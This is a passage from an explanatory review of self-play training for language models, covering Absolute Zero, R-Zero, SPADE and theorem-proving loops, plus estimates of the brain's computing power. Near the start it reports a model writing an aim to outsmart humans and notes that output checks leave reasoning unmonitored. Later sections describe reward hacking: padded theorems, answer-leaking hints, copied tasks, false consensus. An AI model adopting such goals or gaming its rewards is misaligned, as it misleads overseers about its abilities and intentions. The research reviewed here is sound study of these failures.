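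Training the model to choose tasks contributed surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the general version without training the proposer, so the model still wrote tasks but got no reward for good ones. The score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Since the starting score was 39.8, about four fifths of the gain remained. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more, because without them the score fell to 43.8. Most of the benefit came from having a varied supply of checkable problems, rather than from the reward for choosing well that drives the machine in Schmidhuber's theory.

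Zhao and colleagues also reported that, while solving a task, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight, even if people no longer write the tasks. A stray sentence in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it has such a goal. But it does show that checking the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked, since a correct output would pass the Python check whatever the model wrote before it.

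### R-Zero

Absolute Zero's verifier limits the training to programming. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the verifier with a majority vote. Its proposer and solver are separate models that start as copies of the same language model. They take turns training, and each stays frozen while the other learns (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026).

The proposer writes a question and the solver answers it several times. The system treats the most common answer, called the label, as correct. The proposer receives the most reward when about half of the solver's answers agree with the label, and it loses reward for repeating itself. When it is the solver's turn to train, it is rewarded for matching the label.

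Suppose the solver answers a question ten times and gets 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label. If the right answer is 15, the solver loses reward for its three correct answers and learns to answer 12 more often. When all ten answers agree, the label is usually more reliable, but the proposer gets little reward for such questions. Its reward pushes it towards questions that divide the solver, where a majority vote is least reliable. If the questions become harder faster than the solver improves, the labels will become less accurate with each round.

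R-Zero still produced gains when Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested it as a baseline for their own method in *Learning What to Practice*. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 41.8 to 47.9 on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 50.0 to 53.8. Wei and colleagues also list scores of 46.9 and 52.8 for Absolute Zero with the same starting models, which they took from an earlier paper.

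Surprisingly, a fallible vote did slightly better than a reliable verifier, probably because the tests contained no programming, which is what Absolute Zero practises. A less reliable verifier may be worth using if it allows more relevant tasks.

The gains also varied between tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smaller model rose from 72.4 to 90.1, which accounts for nearly half of its improvement across the five mathematics tests. On AMC, a set of competition problems, it rose only from 47.7 to 47.8. The larger model already scored 91.1 on GSM8K before self-play and gained just 1.2 points there. This suggests that self-play helps a small model partly by making it more consistent on problems it can already solve.

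Researchers have since applied the general approach to games, to agents that use software tools and, in *LongZero* (2026), to reasoning over long texts.

### Self-play from random weights

Absolute Zero and R-Zero use no human-made problems during self-play, but they start from language models already trained on a vast amount of human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) describes a proposer and a solver that are neural networks of the same design, and the weights of both (the strengths of their connections) begin as random numbers.

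The proposer writes programs for a very simple universal machine, which can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. The machine has eight basic instructions, such as adding one to a stored number or repeating a group of instructions. It outputs a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The solver tries to predict each byte from the ones before it, as language models do with human writing.

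Any string of instructions counts as a valid program, so even an untrained proposer produces programs that run, though most are useless for learning. Each round mixes new programs with older ones and with slightly altered copies of programs that earned high rewards. The solver then takes one training step on the programs' outputs, and the proposer takes one on its rewards.

#### How the reward works

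Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the proposer for sequences that were hard to predict. They rejected the idea because a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes, which is the problem of television static again. They chose a reward based on two quantities:

- The first is the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each of the solver's weights, how strongly and in which direction a change would affect its predictions on the new sequence.
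- The second is how far each weight has moved since the halfway point of training so far. At round 1,000, this means the change since round 500.

The reward multiplies the two lists weight by weight, adds up the products and ignores the sign:

reward = | sum over all weights of (gradient × recent change) |

The full version also rescales each weight's contribution, which the following example omits. Suppose the solver has two weights and only the first has changed recently, by 0.3. A sequence with gradient (2, 0) gives a reward of 0.6, because learning it would involve the weight that has been changing, while one with gradient (0, 2) gives no reward. Once the solver has mastered a sequence, the gradient is close to zero, perhaps (0.01, 0), and the reward falls to 0.003. Random bytes can produce large gradients, but these should be mostly unrelated to the direction in which the solver has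 been learning.

This reward is close in spirit to compression progress. Cowsik and colleagues also tried a more direct version, which rewarded the actual improvement in the solver's prediction after a training step. It did much worse. On web text, small solvers trained with it needed 7.40 bits to encode each byte, compared with 5.34 for the chosen reward and 8 for blind guessing. Some of the runs with the direct reward became unstable, so the failure may be due more to noisy measurement over a single step than to the principle. Still, it shows that a reward can be sensible in theory and train a proposer badly.

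#### What the solver learned

The test was whether a solver that had seen only the outputs of these programs could predict natural data. Cowsik and colleagues gave it web text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and other data, all written as bytes, without letting it train on any of them. As they spent more computing on self-play, the predictions improved along a smooth curve:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the number of bits the solver needs per byte, C is the amount of computing used, and E is a floor that more computing will not lower. The exponent α sets how fast L falls toward E as C grows. With an exponent of 0.123, ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the gap between L and E. The table compares this exponent with those that other researchers obtained by training on natural data of the same broad kind.

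| Test data | Exponent with self-play | Error removed by tenfold computing | Exponent with natural data | Error removed by tenfold computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 25% | 0.048 to 0.099 | 10% to 20% |
| Images | 0.066 or 0.145, depending on how the pixels are ordered | 14% or 28% | 0.065 to 0.10 | 14% to 21% |
| Sound | 0.260 | 45% | 0.12 to 0.14 | 24% to 28% |

These figures measure only how fast the solvers improve. A solver that has never seen English levels off at a higher error than one trained on it, so it can improve quickly and still end up much worse. Even so, it is remarkable that the same networks improve at predicting text, pictures and sound without having trained on any of them.

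The solvers also learned to infer a rule from examples. Given enough strings paired with their reversals, they could reverse a new string almost every time. In an addition task, the solver first copied earlier numbers, then became less confident, and added correctly after about eight examples.

To test whether the proposer helped, Cowsik and colleagues trained other solvers on random programs for the same machine. These solvers improved far more slowly. The random programs could in principle include anything the proposer might write, so the difference came from how the proposer chose programs.

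The proposer found four types of sequence much sooner than random sampling would be expected to. By round 512, it had written programs for Fibonacci-type sequences, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, as well as sequences that multiply by a fixed number at each step and sequences that follow quadratic and cubic rules. Cowsik and colleagues then drew 164 million random programs, equal to about 160,000 rounds, and found no examples of any of these types. From this they calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that random drawing would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find each type. They had saved the proposer's programs only every 256 rounds, so it may have found the sequences earlier than the records show.

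Unlike the result from Absolute Zero, this result is strong evidence that learning to choose tasks can matter. The results may differ because Absolute Zero's proposer starts as a language model trained on a lot of code, which already writes sensible programs, while the proposer here starts as a random network and has to learn what a sensible program looks like.

#### What it could not learn

Human knowledge still helped where it fitted the data. People had designed artificial grammars to have the nested structure of language, and solvers trained on sequences from these grammars did better than the self-play solvers on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

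Self-play also reduced the amount of data needed in later training. A network trained first by self-play needed 320 million tokens (here, single bytes) to finish learning from sound recordings, compared with 496 million for a network that started with random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The gap in quality between the networks had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and the comparison leaves out the computing used for self-play.

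None of the networks had more than 25 million parameters, while the model in Absolute Zero had 7 billion. No one knows whether the curves continue at that scale. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that larger systems may need a richer programming language that lets the proposer build and reuse its own components.

Self-play would have another limit at any size. Cowsik and colleagues separate universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. A solver could learn from programs that sequences often contain nested parts, but it could not learn the capital of France or the boiling point of mercury through any amount of self-play. It would need data from the world or experiments in it to learn such facts. They therefore see self-play as an addition to natural data, not a replacement. The result is encouraging for Schmidhuber's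 view that machines can discover general regularities on their own, and also supports his more recent emphasis on robots that can run real experiments.

### Generated environments

Answering single questions gives a model a narrow kind of experience. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write whole environments as Python programs. Each program sets up a situation, responds to the solver's moves and determines when the solver gets a reward. An environment could be a word-guessing game with feedback after every guess, or a physics puzzle in which the solver must take measurements before answering. The same model writes the environments and acts as the solver.

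The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and the solver plays both with and without it. The gap between the solver's two average scores makes up 40 percent of the proposer's reward, and the rest favours games that the solver wins about half the time. In one environment about sound, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65. The gap is small when the solver does well both ways, because it has already mastered the game, and when it does badly both ways, in which case the game may be impossible.

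This reward has a weakness, because a hint that reveals too much also produces a large gap. The instructions forbid the proposer to reveal the answer, but in one example the hint nearly revealed it, and the average score rose from 0 to 1.

The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 50.2 to 58.3 on average across eight tests not used in its training. The same model reached 53.0 when trained instead on a fixed set of 400 human-engineered environments. The biggest gains were on puzzles similar to the generated games, including 18.3 points on mathematical puzzles. The model gained 5.4 points on science questions and 4.1 on coding, but only about 1 point on each of two mathematics competitions.

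Training the proposer mattered much more than in Absolute Zero. Without the memory that normally stores past environments, Liu and colleagues' system scored 53.2 with a trained proposer. With an untrained one, it scored 40.5, well below the model's score before any self-play. Writing a good environment is harder than writing a short program, which may be why the proposer had more to learn.

The proposer drew on 15,000 human-written documents about mathematics and science for the games' subject matter. Without them, the score fell to 53.5 and the environments became far less varied. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the proposer cannot write an environment more complex than the underlying model can express.

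Generated environments can misrepresent the real world, a problem that mathematics and programming mostly avoid. The rules of an invented game are correct by definition, but a game about physics can contain false physics and still run perfectly, so a solver could become very good at the game by learning false physics. The automatic checks on the games tested only whether the code was valid and would run. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such environments, found that researchers have good methods for checking correctness but have done less work on measuring how faithfully an environment matches the real situation.

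*MM-Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that interpret images. A proposer invents a visual scene and a question about it, a second model writes code that draws the picture, and a solver answers the question. The method improved scores on a range of visual reasoning tests without training on any existing images.

### What people still supplied

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, rank training methods on a ladder with five levels. At the bottom, people judge individual answers. At the top, which they describe as an ideal, the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. They stress that even a system high on the ladder may depend on goals, data, tools and environments that came from people. In all the experiments here, people chose the learning algorithm and the rule for rewarding or accepting tasks.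 The other contributions differed:

| Experiment | What the system generated | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPlay, Srivastava and colleagues | Tasks, and changes to the network that solved them | The type of network |
| Alice and Bob, Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Situations to reproduce or undo | The simulated worlds and bodies, and the target tasks |
| POET, Wang and colleagues | Obstacle courses | The walking world and the kinds of obstacle |
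| Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues | Programs, inputs and descriptions | A trained language model, three types of task, and Python as the verifier |
| R-Zero | Questions, and labels chosen by vote | A trained language model and the voting rule |
| Zero-data pretraining, Cowsik and colleagues | Programs, and through them all the training data | The universal machine, ten shortcut instructions, and settings tuned on web text and DNA |
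| SPADE, Liu and colleagues | Environments with their rules, rewards and hints | A trained language model, human-written documents, and six categories of skill for the games |
| *MM-Zero* | Scenes, questions and code for drawing pictures | Trained models and the division into three roles |

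## Experiments on why self-generated training stalls or collapses

Schmidhuber's forecast depends on machines that improve for years on tasks they set themselves. Most self-play experiments with language models have been short. When researchers run the training loop longer, progress usually stops, and in some runs the model ends up worse than it started.

### Needlessly complicated theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had. They collected 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The aim was to prove as many as possible. The proposer and the solver both started as DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already knew how to write Lean proofs. Each round has three steps:

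1. For every target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each practice theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, the conclusions of its theorems eventually degenerated into long lists of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80 percent of the practice theorems took this form, compared with under 10 percent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. Such lists probably earned reward because one true alternative makes the whole theorem provable, while the rest make it hard to read. The solver received more practice theorems it could prove, but it proved fewer of the targets.

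Bailey and colleagues prevented this with a third copy of the model, the Guide, which rates every practice theorem:

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has premises it does not need. The score is 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4, so a theorem with a string of unrelated alternatives scores 0 however relevant it is. The proposer's reward is the score times the share of the solver's attempts that fail, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the 30 percent it finds easiest. For example, a theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5.

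With the Guide, the practice theorems stayed about as simple as the targets. After 200 rounds, the small solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model proves in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the solver, which had by then produced about 1,900 outputs per target, including practice. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone is more informative. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to both runs and estimated that self-play would level off 7 percent higher. Self-play also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that the ordinary method never proved, although it used twice as many outputs.

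The Guide accounts for little of this gain. With it, the estimated ceiling was 67.1 percent of the targets, compared with 65.5 percent without it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. A version without the Guide or access to the unsolved targets did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit therefore came from the targets, which are theorems that people had chosen. The measure partly guarantees this result, because a proposer that led the solver into another area of mathematics would get no credit.

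The researchers also shaped the Guide by reading generated theorems during a long trial run, noting their flaws, and rewriting the scoring instructions to penalize those flaws. The Guide did not learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need one that does.

Even the better curve levels off with a third of the theorems unproved. Some of these may be impossible to prove, because automatic translation into Lean introduces errors and the researchers' filter may have missed some of them. Still, the method has an estimated ceiling, so it is some way from unlimited improvement.

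The solver can also stall the loop. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with another common reinforcement learning method, it soon gave almost the same answer on every attempt at a given theorem, so it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

### Rewarding tasks for where they lead

Two tasks can be equally hard while only one of them teaches anything useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that move the solver's weights in the same direction as a set of reference problems would. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the solver's gradient on the new task and its gradient on the reference problems. In a solver with two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a task with gradient (5, 0) earns 1, one with (3, 3) earns 0.71, and one with (0, 5) earns 0.

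A coding experiment modelled on Absolute Zero used a reference set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. Average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding tests and 2.7 points higher on mathematics tests than with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The mathematics gain is uncertain because scores varied by about as much between repeated runs.

*CompassPlay* also used Bailey and colleagues' theorems, but no outside reference set. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof supplied the direction. By round 75, 96 percent of the proposer's eligible theorems were close copies of the ones it had seen, often with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut copying to under 0.5 percent. In a single run of each method, the system with this new reward took 40 percent less computing time to match the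 total that the difficulty reward reached in 150 rounds, but after 150 rounds it had proved only slightly more theorems, 2,031 against 2,010.

### False consensus

Lean gives both of these systems a dependable check. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when parts of such a check are missing. As in Absolute Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. A filter kept out of the training data any program that crashed or gave inconsistent outputs. With the filter off, the system admitted anything it could parse.

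The researchers varied the solver's and proposer's rewards separately. The solver was rewarded either for matching the real output or for agreement among its answers. Under the agreement rule, each of 16 answers received a reward equal to the fraction of the 16 that matched it. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver did badly, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiments on a twin task in a tiny artificial language, where every valid expression has a single whole number as its answer. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the coding task and 0.53 on the twin task.

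| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Coding accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
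| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the coding task, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards.

Rewarding agreement leads to collapse because, like R-Zero's majority vote, it can reward a shared mistake. An answer shared by 4 of the 16 attempts earns 0.25, and one shared by all 16 earns 1, so the solver can raise its reward by giving more uniform answers without becoming more accurate. Once all the answers agree, they earn the same reward, and a method that learns by comparing them can no longer correct errors. In the unfiltered runs with this reward, agreement was almost complete and accuracy almost zero within about 200 steps.

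Without the filter, a solver rewarded for matching the real output also fails, because the training data fills up with programs whose output changes between runs or depends on how the computer displays decimals. The "correct" answer to such a program is partly arbitrary, so the solver learns little from matching it.

With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the coding run collapsed into false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which a solver can most easily settle on a single answer. They also argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation, so the mechanism remains unclear. On the twin task, however, the run that used real outputs in the proposer's reward finished higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

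The twin task separates the two causes of collapse. Solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter, since the language cannot produce an ambiguous answer. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, which means they can agree on wrong answers even when the tasks are clear. The improvements with the filter are less certain here than on the coding task, because the test had only 150 problems and chance can easily move a score by several points at that size.

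Pu and colleagues also tested a leaky filter on the coding task, using the rewards computed without the real output. When the filter let through 5 percent of the bad programs, test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20 percent leak but fell to 0.004 at 40 percent, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have had little warning of the collapse.

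A strict filter kept training stable but did not keep the model improving. In the run that used real outputs for both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. Late in another filtered run, fewer than 1 in 100 of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. Pu and colleagues suggest better curricula or an occasional supply of outside tasks.

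Shared mistakes also build up in systems that learn to search for information. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a proposer that reads documents and writes questions with answers, and a solver that searches for those answers. If the proposer misreads a document, its wrong answer trains the solver. The solver may then repeat the error on a later question about the same document, and the proposer can earn reward because their answers match. Over three rounds, the share of cases where both gave the same wrong answer rose from 0.4 to 6.1 percent with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.3 to 8.8 percent with a 9-billion-parameter model.

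Asking the same model to check each question six more times reduced these shares only to 5.7 and 7.2 percent. Chen and colleagues found that it worked better to split the documents into two groups and score the questions from each group with a solver trained only on the other. The shares fell to 3.0 and 3.7 percent, and average accuracy on search tests rose by more than 8 points with both models. The scoring solver still made mistakes, but it had not learned them from the documents whose questions it scored.

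### Collapse with a working checker

A model can collapse even when the tasks are good and the checker works. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of competitive programming problems, with an automatic grader and a simple form of reinforcement learning. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in shorter runs with several random seeds and a smaller model.

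The model had not set these tasks, so bad self-generated tasks cannot be the cause. Lin suggests that training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows it to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn reward. Over ten successive stretches of training, stopping each stretch soon after its peak raised the simple method's final score from 11.8 percent to 22.2 percent. A newer method, which compares each answer with others to the same problem, reached 20.7 percent without early stopping. Of three runs that combined this method with early stopping, one still fell to zero.

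In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed six self-training methods for 15 rounds and found that all of them improved, levelled off and then declined. With R-Zero's method, accuracy on unseen mathematics problems peaked at 43.0 percent in round 4 and had fallen to 28.9 percent by round 15. Over the same rounds, the number of different correct solutions the model found per problem fell by 47 percent.

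Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training data. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. If it predicted them equally well, the new round contained little that was new. The measure resembles Schmidhuber's compression progress, but it compares one predictor on two sets of data rather than two compressors on the same data. In all six methods, it dropped close to zero one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. A developer can use it to stop training in time, but stopping only preserves what the model has learned. In Wang and colleagues' own system, adding selected outside examples after that point raised the mathematics average by another 2.1 points.

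### Loss of variety

A proposer whose questions become repetitive may still score well on variety if it writes longer ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that the variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by how many different word pairs they contained, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure then recovered, mainly because the questions had become extremely long, which apparently also made them harder.

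The researchers' remedy, R-Few, anchors training with human examples. It gives the proposer zero to five of them each time it writes a question, and it trains the solver on a mix of human and generated questions of middling difficulty. The examples come from a collection of 232,000 questions gathered from the web. The "few" in the name is relative, because even 1 percent of the collection is about 2,300 questions.

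| Training | Average score, 4-billion-parameter model | Average score, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary training on the whole collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better with self-play and a twentieth of the human questions than with all of the human questions and no self-play. The smaller model did clearly better with all of the human questions and no self-play. Examples from one subject tended to help most in that subject.

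*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also finds that the variety of the proposer's questions stagnates early in R-Zero's training, at about the time the solver stops improving. It suggests that this happens because ordinary language has no rules like Go's for testing a question. Go's rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so self-play always produces a valid game.

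People can restore some variety by deciding what the tasks should cover. In *Tool-R0* (2026), Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues trained a model to use software tools. They expected free-form requests for tasks to produce only a few patterns, so they had the system draw a subject, a type of context and a number of tools from user-defined lists, then asked the proposer for a matching task.

A comparison in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much example instructions can increase the variety of requests a model generates. Each model or method generated 1,000 requests, and the researchers estimated how many distinct kinds there were. DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of about 12 kinds without any examples. The best method for using a pool of 175 example instructions as starting points produced about 29, more than the 20 in the pool itself.

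For tasks such as creative writing, the judge is also a weak point. The same researchers gave models pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Most models chose the better answer about half the time or less without a written list of criteria, and in 64 to 84 percent of cases with one.

A judge that learns may do better. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a judge alongside the proposer and solver, using pairs of answers in which they could assume beforehand which was better. The solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver practises answering. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should also beat one the solver writes in a single attempt. These assumptions don't hold for every pair, but they don't depend on the judge's own ratings. Performance kept improving for at least ten rounds,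 while the rival methods declined after two, and the advantage on tasks without a checkable answer averaged 8 points. This is good evidence that self-play can continue without a strict verifier, but it doesn't show that a system can develop its own judgment from nothing, since the judge began as a model that other researchers had trained to rate answers.

### Faults to fix, or a lasting need for outside help

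Many of these failures look like faults in early methods. Convoluted theorems, copied theorems and shared mistakes became much rarer after fairly simple changes to the reward or the scoring. Lin's model collapsed even though its tasks and grader came from outside, which points to a weakness in reinforcement learning that better algorithms may remove. Bailey and colleagues add that people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they can check their own answers only imperfectly.

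But most of the remedies that raised the final level of ability also brought in something from outside. Bailey and colleagues supplied target theorems, R-Few used thousands of human questions, and Chu and colleagues started with a trained judge. Pu and colleagues' filtered runs give the clearest evidence for a lasting limit, because the proposer ran short of useful tasks even though the checker worked and training was stable. Splitting the documents in two is a partial exception, since it added a judge with different mistakes but no new information. The documents still came from people.

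The evidence that self-generated training needs some outside check is stronger than the evidence that it needs people. A Python interpreter or a laboratory experiment can provide such a check. *PhysEvolve* (2026) extends the approach to physics by having the proposer write small simulations that a computer runs to find the answer, though, as with SPADE's games, the simulated physics may be false. Schmidhuber's curious machines were meant to interact with the world, so a need for outside information would not refute his forecast. It would make the pace of improvement depend on how quickly machines can collect that information, as well as on their computing power.

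The main experiments here trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may stall much later. A good test would give a large model a reliable checker but no human targets, train it for far more than 200 rounds, and measure whether it keeps improving on problems it has never seen. The self-play experiment that started from random weights comes closest, but its networks were tiny and learned only to predict sequences.

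## Estimates of the brain's computing power

A brain has no FLOP/s rating as a computer chip does, because it does not do arithmetic on stored numbers. "More computing power than a brain" therefore has no single meaning. The most thorough attempt to give it one is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

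He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river when the only bridge you can study is an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, you can still work out how many bricks would do the same job, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to until you say what you want to know.

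Carlsmith estimates how much computing power is enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. The minimum needed could be much lower. The brain's "equivalent" could mean several things, such as the computing power needed to do the same tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, or to do them with software that engineers could realistically find. The second has no single value until someone decides how brain-like the machine must be.

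If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a computer that exceeds it has sufficient raw speed, but a slower one may also be fast enough. A commenter in the forum thread *Joe Carlsmith with a really detailed report on computational upper bounds* wrote that a human brain at normal speed and a hamster brain running 1,000 times faster would be very different despite having similar FLOP/s.

### Counting spikes

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the connection between two neurons, it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The first of Carlsmith's four methods estimates the computing needed to reproduce this signalling:

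- The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total.
- Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second.
- Each arrival takes 1 to 100 operations to model, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One operation is enough if a spike only adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the receiving neuron's voltage. The higher figure allows for complications. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one earlier estimate includes 40 operations for that.

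Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but their average rate is much lower because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Many estimates assume much higher rates. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16. At one calculation per second, the same method gives 10^14. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, to get 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At one spike per second, the result would be below 10^15. The paper also gives 6.2 × 10^18 from a second method, which it describes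 as equivalent to the first.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update every neuron many times a second, even when nothing happens. The cost depends on how much detail it includes:

| Model of a neuron | Operations | Total for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s |
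| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 per millisecond | About 10^15 FLOP/s |
| The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 1,200 per millisecond | About 10^17 FLOP/s |

This is the same range as for the synapses. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model includes more detail than a machine would need to match the brain's abilities.

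His figure for synapses depends on counting operations only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one operation per update, and at least 99.9 percent of those operations would be for synapses where no spike was arriving.

### Scaling up from vision

The second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that first processes what we see. He assumed the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

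In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of his findings, Carlsmith shows that estimates based on the retina depend heavily on how they are scaled up to the whole brain. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's retina figure by this range gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

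The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. But the newer networks may use much more computing than the job requires. The starting figures differ by a factor of at least 10,000, even though the retina is unusually easy to study, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

A similar calculation uses the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes, in his middle case, that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity. Scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his values for the accuracy factor and the share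 of the cortex "very made-up", and other assumptions give answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler compared several AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

### Energy and communication

The third method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. At body temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every arithmetic operation erased only one bit, a perfectly efficient computer with the brain's power supply could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each operation erased eight bits, it could perform about 10^21.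 With current designs for multiplication circuits, the limit would be about 10^19.

In theory, a physical process can carry out a complicated computation while erasing very few bits, so a computer imitating the brain with ordinary arithmetic could need more operations than this limit allows. Carlsmith still thinks that matching the brain's abilities is unlikely to require more than the limit, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that the brain works far below it.

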